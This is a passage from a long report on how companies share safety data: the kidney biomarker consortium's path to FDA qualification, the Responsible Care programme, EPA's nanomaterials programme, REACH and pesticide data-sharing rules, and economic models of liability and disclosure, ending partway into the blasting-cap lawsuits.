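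Results on a company's own compounds are much harder to share, as a European project called eTOX found. It began in 2010, when 13 drug companies agreed to pool animal safety studies from their archives. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* explains that most such studies never become public. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* reports that most companies needed permission from their research heads and patent groups for each chemical structure or report. Some companies regarded data on marketed drugs as the most sensitive, while others worried more about drugs in development. Even an abandoned compound could be valuable if someone later found another use for it. To protect the data, the project relied on contracts, access controls and ways of disguising chemical structures.

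eTOX still collected more than 4,000 studies. A later European project, eTRANSAFE, shared over 10,000, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025). Drug companies can therefore pool product data on a large scale, but only after negotiations that the kidney project largely avoided.

### Forty-three studies in rats

The kidney project followed the original plan only loosely. Merck and Novartis identified and tested the new markers before sharing their findings with the other members, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium considered 22 candidates and decided it had enough data to submit seven.

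The main evidence consisted of 43 rat studies, each lasting up to about three weeks. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) credits 20 of them to Merck, 19 to Novartis and four to the FDA. Merck tested eleven compounds that damage the kidneys and nine that do not. Novartis tested eight that do and two that do not, and all four compounds the FDA tested damage the kidneys.

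In a typical study, researchers gave groups of three to six rats different doses of a compound and collected their urine and blood. A pathologist examined a slice of kidney and graded the damage from 0 to 5. The researchers then assessed how well each marker distinguished the rats with visible damage from those without it.

To answer this, the companies calculated a score for each marker called the area under the curve. A perfect marker scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A score of 0.89 means that if one picked an injured rat and an uninjured rat at random, the marker would be higher in the injured one 89 per cent of the time. Novartis's data, from 739 rats, gave these scores:

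| Part of the kidney injured | New urine markers | BUN | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubules, which process the filtered fluid | KIM-1 0.89; clusterin 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Glomeruli, which do the filtering | cystatin C 0.90; β2-microglobulin 0.89; total protein 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Merck's studies also covered albumin, trefoil factor-3 and kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), a protein that damaged tubule cells shed into the urine. The consortium claimed that six of the seven markers outperformed at least one of the older blood tests, and that all seven added information to those tests.

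The FDA's reviewers challenged these scores. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) describes a dispute over rats that had received a toxic drug and had a raised marker, but whose kidneys looked normal. The consortium wanted to exclude these animals because the marker might have detected an injury before it became visible, or in a part of the kidney that nobody had examined. The reviewers replied that the consortium had not shown this, and counted the animals as false alarms, which lowered the markers' scores.

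They also objected that the pathologists had known which rats received which dose, and might have been quicker to see damage in a heavily dosed animal. They proposed that Merck and Novartis grade each other's slides. The consortium instead arranged for a pathologist at SRI International to grade 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies. SRI was not part of Merck or Novartis, but it had helped to found C-Path and was an original member of the consortium. The slides were also imperfectly disguised, so the pathologist could perhaps have guessed the dose groups.

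The reviewers had good reason to ask for a second reading. In 42 per cent of cases on the Novartis slides, the two readings disagreed about whether the animal was injured. KIM-1 scored 0.95 on the first reading and 0.82 on the second, still above creatinine at 0.62 and BUN at 0.53. On the Merck slides, KIM-1 again did better than the blood tests, but the second reading did not establish that albumin did.

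There was less independent repetition than the consortium's founders had planned. KIM-1 was the only new marker that all three laboratories measured, and they never analysed portions of the same urine samples to compare results. Even so, their warning thresholds for KIM-1 were close. Each laboratory set its threshold so that 95 per cent of uninjured rats fell below it, which gave a 1.87-fold rise at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at the FDA. This agreement is fairly good evidence for KIM-1, but the case for each of the other six markers rested on data from a single company.

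### What the regulators accepted

The FDA accepted all seven markers on 14 April 2008, ten months after the first submission, and the European agency adopted its conclusions the same month. FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008) accepts the markers only for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside the standard blood tests and microscopic examination. The FDA did not accept them for routine monitoring of patients, and would decide case by case whether a company could use them in a human trial. The European agency explained that the consortium had too little data on whether the markers rose and fell with the injury over time.

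The FDA had helped set up the body whose evidence it was judging, and some of that evidence came from the FDA's own laboratory. This could have made the review too lenient, but the reviewers' objections and the limits they imposed suggest that any such effect was small. The European agency also examined the data, although it worked jointly with the FDA.

The agencies were piloting a new kind of review, so nobody knew at the outset what evidence they would want. The consortium made eight supplementary submissions between August and November 2007, most of them answering reviewers' questions. Its members shared the cost of learning what the agencies wanted. A company applying alone would have borne all of it, like the pioneering device makers in Stern's study.

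Regulators call this kind of acceptance *qualification*. Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015), in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, define it as a formal conclusion that drug developers can use a method with regulatory certainty within a stated "context of use". The context specifies what the method is for and how to interpret its results. Once the FDA has qualified a marker, any drug developer can use it in that context without submitting the evidence again.

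### Why members paid for something others could use

Qualification therefore lets other companies free-ride on the consortium's members, who pay a fee and contribute staff time and research. The consortium nevertheless grew from eight companies to sixteen by 2008 and eighteen by 2015.

Members could follow the data and the reviewers' questions during 2007. The agencies had published their own reviews by January 2009, so members had a lead of a year or more over outsiders. Most of the detailed results appeared later, in ten papers in May 2010, according to C-Path's *Critical Path Institute's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue*.

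The companies also had some influence over the method. The consortium chose which markers to put forward, agreed on a standard vocabulary for describing kidney damage, and proposed the contexts of use. A company that had built its research around KIM-1 would rather see the FDA accept KIM-1 than a marker it had never measured.

Merck and Novartis had already paid for much of the work. The European agency noted that the companies had often collected the data retrospectively, and Blank and colleagues observed that the original studies had been designed to characterise drugs rather than markers. Sharing the results cost these companies little, and their private tests were worth much less without outside acceptance. This probably explains why they went first better than the other two reasons do. It explains less about the companies that joined without data of their own, which presumably came mainly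 for early knowledge. Companies seldom publish such calculations, so these motives are inferred from how the consortium worked.

The rules on patents gave companies another reason to join. Members could patent safety tests they developed through the collaboration, but had to give other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. Members may have had to pay for that access, since Wechsler (2006), in *Washington Report*, describes it as an opportunity to license the technology. Companies outside the collaboration were not promised access. They would be able to rely on the FDA's acceptance of a marker, but might still need a patent holder's permission to run the test.

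Wechsler also reports that "dozens of lawyers" had to define an area of pre-competitive work that would not violate antitrust law. Congress had already limited the antitrust risks of some joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but the companies evidently still wanted firm boundaries. They signed a legal agreement before their working groups shared methods and results. Woosley's list of what could be shared includes safety tests, data standards and knowledge of diseases, and leaves out prices and plans for particular drugs. To preserve confidentiality, the FDA kept records on individual animals in restricted files and published summaries and graphs.

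Wechsler warned that such projects could still collapse if participants did not do their share or fought over intellectual property. The kidney project did not collapse, though two of its sixteen companies supplied nearly all the animal data.

### Ten years from rats to people

After the 2008 decision, the companies were already midway through designing a human trial of the markers, according to Pink Sheet's *Nephrotoxicity Biomarker Prepares For Clinic After FDA Blesses Animal Test*, but the FDA did not qualify a kidney marker for use in people until August 2018.

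Human evidence was harder to get because researchers could not check the markers against kidney tissue. Comparing them with creatinine was unsatisfactory because the markers were meant to detect injuries that creatinine missed. The cheapest source of data would have been drug trials that were already running, but the Institute of Medicine reported that companies had few incentives and many disincentives to add unproven markers to these trials. For example, a company might get an alarming result that neither it nor the FDA knew how to interpret.

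In 2014 the FDA and the European agency tried to improve these incentives with a "letter of support". In it, the agency publicly calls a marker promising and encourages companies to collect and share data on it, but does not qualify the marker. The consortium was the first applicant to receive one from either agency.

The 2018 application came jointly from the consortium and a partnership run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. It combined six urine markers into a single measure. Three of them (KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C) were among the seven that the agencies had accepted for rats. FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* explains the calculation. Researchers divide each marker's level after treatment by its level before, having adjusted both for how concentrated the urine is. If *F*₁ to *F*₆ are the six ratios for one volunteer, the composite measure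 is their geometric mean:

*CM = (F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆)^(1/6)*

If three of the six markers double and three stay the same, the composite is about 1.41. Researchers then take the geometric mean of the composites for everyone who received the same dose, and compare it with the variation expected in healthy people who have taken no drug. Averaging can hide a large rise in one marker. If one quadruples and the other five do not change, the composite is only 1.26. The FDA therefore advises researchers to also investigate any marked rise in a single marker or a single person.

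Two small human studies supported the application. The consortium paid for one of them, which measured the normal variation in 76 healthy volunteers who took no drug. The other used samples from 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer usually affecting the lining of the lungs. Of these, 35 had received cisplatin, 13 of whom had developed kidney injury, and four had surgery alone. That study's main purpose was to find the highest tolerable dose of a chemotherapy treatment, and its doctors had not collected urine at consistent times.

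The FDA limited the qualification to healthy volunteers, partly because the patients' baseline measurements already fell outside the healthy range. The composite is for phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, and only when there is already reason to suspect that the drug may injure the kidney tubules. Researchers must use it alongside the standard tests, and may use it to compare groups but not to monitor an individual's safety. Nobody had confirmed its thresholds on a separate set of people.

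C-Path's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium and Critical Path Institute Achieve the First Ever Qualification* describes the decision as the FDA's first qualification of a safety marker for clinical use. It was a modest result for ten years' work. *Qualification Determination Letter* (Leptak and Stockbridge, 2018) shows that the FDA decided less than seven months after receiving the complete application. Most of the decade went to earlier consultation and to producing human data that no company had much reason to collect alone.

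### Is qualification worth the wait?

Critics regard qualification as slow and little used, and the European figures partly support them. Of 77 procedures for markers between 2008 and 2020, nine ended in a favourable opinion. Applicants often ask only for advice on what to study next, so the other 68 were not all failures. Applicants also cause some of the delay. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA's qualification of novel methodologies* (2024) found that many had not adequately described or justified the context of use, or how they would validate the method.

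The quicker letters of support also carry risks. In 2019 the European agency withdrew its letter for a liver marker after misconduct at one of the centres collaborating on the research. *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol* criticises such letters as hasty and blames them for creating hype about unproven markers. Pooling evidence spreads the cost of the work, but bad data from one partner can then affect all of them.

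It is harder to judge how much companies use the kidney markers. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)* describes them as routine in safety assessment throughout the industry, but HESI ran a parallel project on kidney markers and has an interest in calling them a success. The 2018 composite is bound to have limited use, since few phase 1 trials test a drug that researchers already suspect of harming the kidneys.

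The work has continued slowly. Bioanalysis Zone's *FDA endorses urine biomarker panel for monitoring drug-related kidney injury risks* reports that the FDA has since accepted a plan for qualifying a new panel of urine markers, intended for people with normal kidney function. Acceptance means only that the FDA agrees with how the applicants intend to make their case. They still had to submit the full evidence, according to MedPath's *FDA Advances Early Detection of Kidney Injury with New Urine Biomarker Panel*. As of July 2026, C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page listed the 2018 composite and a liver marker called GLDH among the consortium's qualified clinical tests.

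## Voluntary programmes and compulsory data sharing among chemical makers

Drug companies cannot sell a drug until a regulator is satisfied with the evidence. Makers of industrial chemicals long faced no such requirement for most of their products, so they had less reason to study hazards and even less reason to share their findings. The US chemical industry first tried a voluntary code of conduct. Later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to volunteer data on a new class of materials, and the European Union passed a law that makes competitors share safety tests and split the cost.

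### A code of conduct after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

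The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme in which every member had to take part. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices for companies to follow, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper.

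Each company assessed its own progress once a year and reported it to the association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement.

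### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. Their emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants report how much of each listed chemical they release every year.

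Some of these chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the researchers weighted each one by its toxicity. They used the amounts at which US law requires emergency action after a spill. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each sector and year, and compared it with what the plant did emit:

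*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector*

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. By this measure, companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than companies that stayed out, and they also tended to work in dirtier sectors.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members may well have become cleaner too. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members improved no faster than they had before the code existed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of regulators and campaigners to the companies outside it.

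The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more.

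Companies might join because they expect trouble reducing their pollution, which could make membership look like the cause of their slow progress. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to avoid this problem by using reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme, although nothing about that plant has changed.

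Their working paper found that members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants outside the programme. The published version, which covered more plants, found that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another owned by the same company, which may not always be true. But neither version found a benefit, nor did King and Lenox.

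### Why weak performers join

A code without penalties is most attractive to the companies with the worst records. Suppose membership brings a clean company $2 million in goodwill and a dirty company $8 million, because the clean company's record already reassures people. The clean company already complies with the code, but the dirty company would have to spend $10 million to do so, and therefore gains from membership only if it joins without complying.

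The dirty company stays out if someone checks compliance, because it would lose $2 million by joining. If nobody checks, it can sign the code, spend almost nothing and keep most of the $8 million. Outsiders can then no longer use membership to tell the two companies apart, and once they realise this, the label loses value for the clean company too.

King and Lenox describe other benefits of membership for weak performers. A company with a poor record can learn more from its peers, because it has not yet made the cheap and easy improvements. If it is sued after an accident, it can also argue that it followed accepted industry practice.

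Large companies, those that focused on chemicals and those with well-known names were more likely to be members, presumably because they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. DuPont, for example, might have found it worthwhile to improve the industry's image even if others contributed nothing. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left, so the dirty members had been there from the start.

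### Accidents and the industry's reputation

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

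The benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. They also point out that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This could explain why a code without penalties did better on accidents than on pollution.

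The programme's founders also wanted to stop one company's accident from hurting the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tested whether the programme did this by examining share prices after 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The study left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, it measured how far the shares of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected value over five days.

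| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

Barnett and King tested whether investors had gradually forgotten about Bhopal, and found no evidence that they had. Another possible explanation is the standard for preventing chemical accidents that the federal workplace safety agency introduced in 1992. But before Responsible Care, an accident at a company in the trade association did more damage to other companies than an accident at a company outside it, and afterwards this extra damage disappeared. The new standard would not easily explain that change, which suggests that the programme itself had some effect.

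Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information. Members held thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, and the association spent millions on advertising. But in 1998 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, contacted members' plants and found that only a quarter were willing and able to provide information that the programme required them to share.

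Non-members' shares gained as much protection as members' shares, so free riders could benefit from the improved reputation, as in the five-firm example. If the studies of pollution are right, the industry gained this reputation without any extra reduction in members' emissions. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. A chemical company can prosper if the public merely believes it has become cleaner, whereas fishermen who don't protect their fish will soon have nothing to catch, however good their reputation.

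### What outside auditors changed

The association began checking its members in 1996, using reviewers from other chemical companies who did not look for breaches of regulations. In 2002 it approved a stricter system that required every member to have a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to comply. They must renew the certificate every three years.

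King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would separate clean companies from dirty ones. Two later studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

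One likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to Responsible Care.

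Failing an audit also needs to have consequences. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. King and Lenox report that INPO, the nuclear utilities' institute, twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

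### Asking for data on a new technology

The EPA tried a voluntary approach to nanoscale materials, whose structures are about 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. A substance can become stronger or more reactive at this scale, which makes it useful but may also create new hazards.

US law already required companies to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical. But the EPA did not count a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as new if its molecular identity was the same. A company could therefore start selling such a material without a new review, and the EPA might know little about it.

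In January 2008, the EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. In the basic part, companies would have six months to submit whatever information they already had. In the in-depth part, they would work with the EPA to plan and pay for new tests. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information on 123 materials by 8 December 2008, and seven more companies had promised to. Only four companies had agreed to take part in new testing: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. Their materials were carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle.

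The EPA estimated that the submissions left out about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. The estimate was rough because nobody had a complete list of such materials. The agency had combined a database of materials for sale with one of consumer products, and neither reliably showed what companies were making in the United States. Even so, the gap was too large to be explained by flaws in the databases alone.

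The submissions also contained little of the evidence the EPA most needed. Companies usually described the material, its uses and their handling precautions, but very few supplied studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. The Environmental Defense Fund complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* that companies had also marked much of the information as confidential, so the public could not see it.

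The EPA still called the programme a success because it had learned a lot in less than a year, especially about materials in research and development. But it acknowledged that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". A similar British programme had received only 11 submissions since September 2006.

The companies had reason to be reluctant, since a new toxicity study costs more than sending existing information and may reveal a hazard that leads to regulation. Taking part could also attract the regulator's attention. The EPA reported that the programme had helped it find several companies that should have notified it about their carbon nanotubes or fullerenes, which the agency classed as new chemicals.

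After the disappointing response, the EPA said it would consider making companies report what they knew and carry out tests. It issued the reporting rule on 12 January 2017, almost nine years after the voluntary programme began. According to the EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the rule took effect that August and required makers and processors to report once on production, uses, exposure and any health and safety data they had. It did not require them to produce new data.

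The EPA has had more success when a company needs its permission. Since 2005 it has reviewed more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals, and it has sometimes required tests or restricted how companies could use the material. A company has a strong reason to supply evidence before it can start selling a product, but it may lose that reason once the product is on the market.

### No data, no market

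The European Union applied that principle to both old and new chemicals. Its REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) came into force in June 2007. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a substance a year unless they have registered it with the required safety information. The law requires more tests at higher volumes and exempts some substances. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the substances already on the market, and by then they had registered more than 20,000 substances.

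Companies that make the same substance must register it jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the shared safety data, and the others refer to it and supply details of their own businesses. A company may submit some of its data separately if sharing would cost it too much or reveal commercially sensitive information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data, but it must justify doing so.

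The rules are strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, which a company may not repeat. It must instead ask the owner for permission to use the results, and the two sides must make every effort to agree on a price that is "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory". A company may also ask to share the results of other tests, but it is free to repeat those itself.

Article 25 of REACH limits data sharing to technical information, mainly the properties of the substance. Competitors may not exchange information about their production capacities, sales volumes or market shares.

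### What a late entrant pays

Suppose four companies jointly register a solvent. The tests cost €1.2 million, so each pays €300,000. Two years later a fifth company wants to sell the same solvent. If it needs all the data, it pays a one-fifth share, €240,000, and each of the original four gets €60,000 back.

Suppose the newcomer plans to sell so little that the law requires only a third of the data from it. Companies pay only for the data they need, so it owes a fifth of the €400,000 which that third cost, or €80,000. Each of the original four gets back €20,000.

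| | Before the fifth company joins | After, if it needs all the data | After, if it needs a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each original company | €300,000 | €240,000 | €280,000 |
| Cost to the fifth company | none | €240,000 | €80,000 |

This is close to the version of the five-firm example in which only firms that pay may use the test method. A company can avoid the cost only by staying out of the market. Waiting still has some advantages, because a newcomer keeps its money for longer and already knows that the solvent passed its tests. After twelve years, other companies can use the study summaries for their own registrations without paying, but few businesses would give up twelve years of sales to save €80,000.

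The rule is less favourable to a company whose data are valuable because its rivals lack them, since the company can recover a share of the testing costs but not the commercial advantage it loses by sharing the data. In the five-firm example, REACH would require the technical leader to share the results of any animal tests without compensating it for the $25 million that secrecy was worth.

### Disputes, small firms and poor data

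Companies can easily disagree about a fair price. The original companies may want to charge for years of administration as well as for the tests, or for a study that the newcomer considers unnecessary. Newcomers complained that they had to pay a fixed sum for a "letter of access", which let them rely on the joint data, without seeing how the sellers had calculated the price. More detailed rules, which the EU introduced in 2016, require companies to itemise their costs, separate the tests from the administration, and arrange refunds for when more companies join. If companies cannot agree on how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share of those that apply to it.

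When negotiations fail, a newcomer can take the dispute to the European Chemicals Agency, which considers whether each side made every effort to reach an agreement. If the newcomer did, the agency can allow it to use the tests in return for a share of their cost. The agency does not set the price, but the owner can go to a national court to recover what it is owed.

Equal shares are hard on small firms because they pay more per tonne sold. If the fifth company sells 50 tonnes of solvent in its first year, its €80,000 comes to €1,600 per tonne. An original member that sells 5,000 tonnes pays €280,000, or €56 per tonne. Small firms get a discount on the fees they pay to the agency, but that does not reduce what they owe for the data. The companies may choose a different formula, such as charging larger producers more, but they would have to apply it without telling one another their sales.

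Compulsory sharing does not guarantee good data. All the registrants rely on the same joint submission, so any mistake in it affects them all. A company that has bought a letter of access has little reason to pay for better tests if its registration is already valid. The agency's detailed checks have often found important information missing. However, the agency concentrates on suspicious files, so the results do not show how common the problem is across all registrations. In 2020 the EU raised the share of registrations that the agency must check from 5 to 20 per cent.

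The European Commission planned to propose a wider revision of REACH by the end of 2025. Its ideas included limiting registrations to ten years and making it easier to cancel deficient ones, which would give companies a reason to keep their data up to date. In September 2025, the Commission's review board gave a negative opinion on the revision's impact assessment. The Commission made no proposal by the end of the year, so the existing system of registration and data sharing was still in place at the start of 2026.

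### Pesticides and the price of a rival's data

The United States already had a similar system for pesticides, which companies must register with the EPA before selling. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, as Congress amended it in 1978, a later applicant can rely on an earlier company's tests if it offers to pay. If the two cannot agree on the amount, an arbitrator decides. The EPA can register the new product before the arbitrator decides, so the first company cannot keep a competitor out by prolonging the dispute.

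The law gives pioneers more protection than REACH does. A company that registers a new active ingredient can keep others from relying on its data for ten years. This gives it time to profit from its research, but competitors that want to enter sooner must get its permission or repeat the tests. Competitors can use other data if they offer compensation during the first fifteen years after submission, and free of charge after that.

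Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such data, argued that the government was taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets in the data could be property. But Monsanto had no constitutional claim over data it submitted after the 1978 amendments took effect, because it knew by then how the EPA could use the data. The Court also held that avoiding duplicate tests and letting competitors enter the market sooner was a legitimate public purpose.

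The Court took a different view of data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. If the EPA used those data for a competitor's benefit and arbitration did not fully compensate Monsanto, the government might have to make up the difference. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products*, the Court upheld binding arbitration as a way to set the compensation. A US regulator that plans to make companies share their tests is therefore in a much stronger legal position if it announces the terms before it collects the data.

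## How aviation shares safety data despite the risk of lawsuits

A pesticide company that has to share a test can recover part of what the test cost, but it gets nothing back if an injured person's lawyers later use the test against it. Records of failures obtained in discovery can prove that a company knew of a hazard and when it found out. In many US states, proof that a company knowingly ignored a serious danger can also support punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company.

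Sharing adds to this legal risk. Copies of the record end up in several companies' files, and news of a rival's accident can count as notice of the same danger in a company's own product. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to share its findings, or not to look for the hazard at all.

### Whether to look for a hazard

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines how liability affects a company's decision to study a danger. Suppose, for example, that a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its battery has a flaw. A test costs $2 million. If the flaw exists, it will cause $100 million of harm unless the company spends $10 million on a fix.

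Testing first costs $4 million on average (2 + 20% × 10). Fixing the battery without testing costs $10 million, and doing nothing causes $20 million of harm on average. Society is better off if the company tests.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. It therefore weighs the same three figures as society and chooses to test. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts consider only what the company actually knew, it can skip the test and owe nothing. If they also consider what it should have known, skipping the test could cost it $20 million, so it will test.

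*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* argues that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, can encourage people to learn about the risks they create. But when a technology is new, a court may struggle to decide which tests a careful company would have run.

### What happens if companies must publish what they find

If a regulator tries to solve the problem by making companies disclose every result, this can backfire, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and customers cannot tell whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers are suspicious of a silent company, but it still makes some sales because it may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory,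 a company that gets a bad result can no longer stay silent and pass as one that hasn't tested.

A simple example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a million customers value a product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each unit costs $10 to make. Half of all products cause an average of $10 of harm per unit, and the other half cause an average of $50. Suppose also that customers bear the harm, each company charges its most profitable price, and two-thirds of companies test when disclosure is voluntary.

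| What customers see | Harm they expect per unit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A good result | $10 | $16m |
| No result, where disclosure is compulsory | $30 | $9m |
| No result, where disclosure is voluntary | $40 | $6.25m |
| A bad result | $50 | $4m |

The $40 figure reflects customers' suspicion. Out of 300 companies, 200 test their products, and 100 of those get bad results and hide them. The other 100 companies never test, and 50 of them also have dangerous products. So 150 of the 200 silent companies are selling something dangerous.

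When companies must disclose test results, testing raises a company's average profit from $9 million to $10 million, a gain of $1 million. When disclosure is voluntary, testing raises it from $6.25 million to about $11.1 million, a gain of nearly $4.9 million. A company whose test costs $3 million will therefore run it only if disclosure is voluntary, although it will then hide the result half the time.

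Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the benefit of the additional good news outweighs the harm from the hidden bad news and the extra testing doesn't cost too much. Adding liability for negligence changes little in their model, because companies take enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference, because the price already includes the risk and customers who know they will be compensated don't need to know what it is. This result holds only if injured customers always receive full compensation, which is doubtful after an accident large enough to bankrupt the manufacturer.

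A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, but it would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

The model also assumes that every company makes a different product, so one company's bad result has no effect on the others. But some companies' products share a hazard. A bad result for one maker's battery, for example, may hurt sales of every similar battery, which gives its competitors a reason to prefer that nobody runs the test.

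### The blasting-cap makers

Companies that study a hazard together may also be sued as a group. In the 1950s, children across the United States injured themselves with blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite. The individual caps carried no warning, and the explosion often destroyed the markings that identified the maker. The manufacturers collected accident reports through their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives.

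In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc*, federal judge Weinstein (1972) ruled on two related lawsuits over children injured by blasting caps. In one, *Chance*, the families of thirteen children did not know who had made the caps, so they sued six manufacturers and their trade association, which together made up virtually the whole US industry. According to the families, the association's own figures showed between 86 and 137 such accidents a year. They also alleged that the companies had jointly considered putting warnings on the caps, decided against it, and lobbied against laws that would have required warnings.

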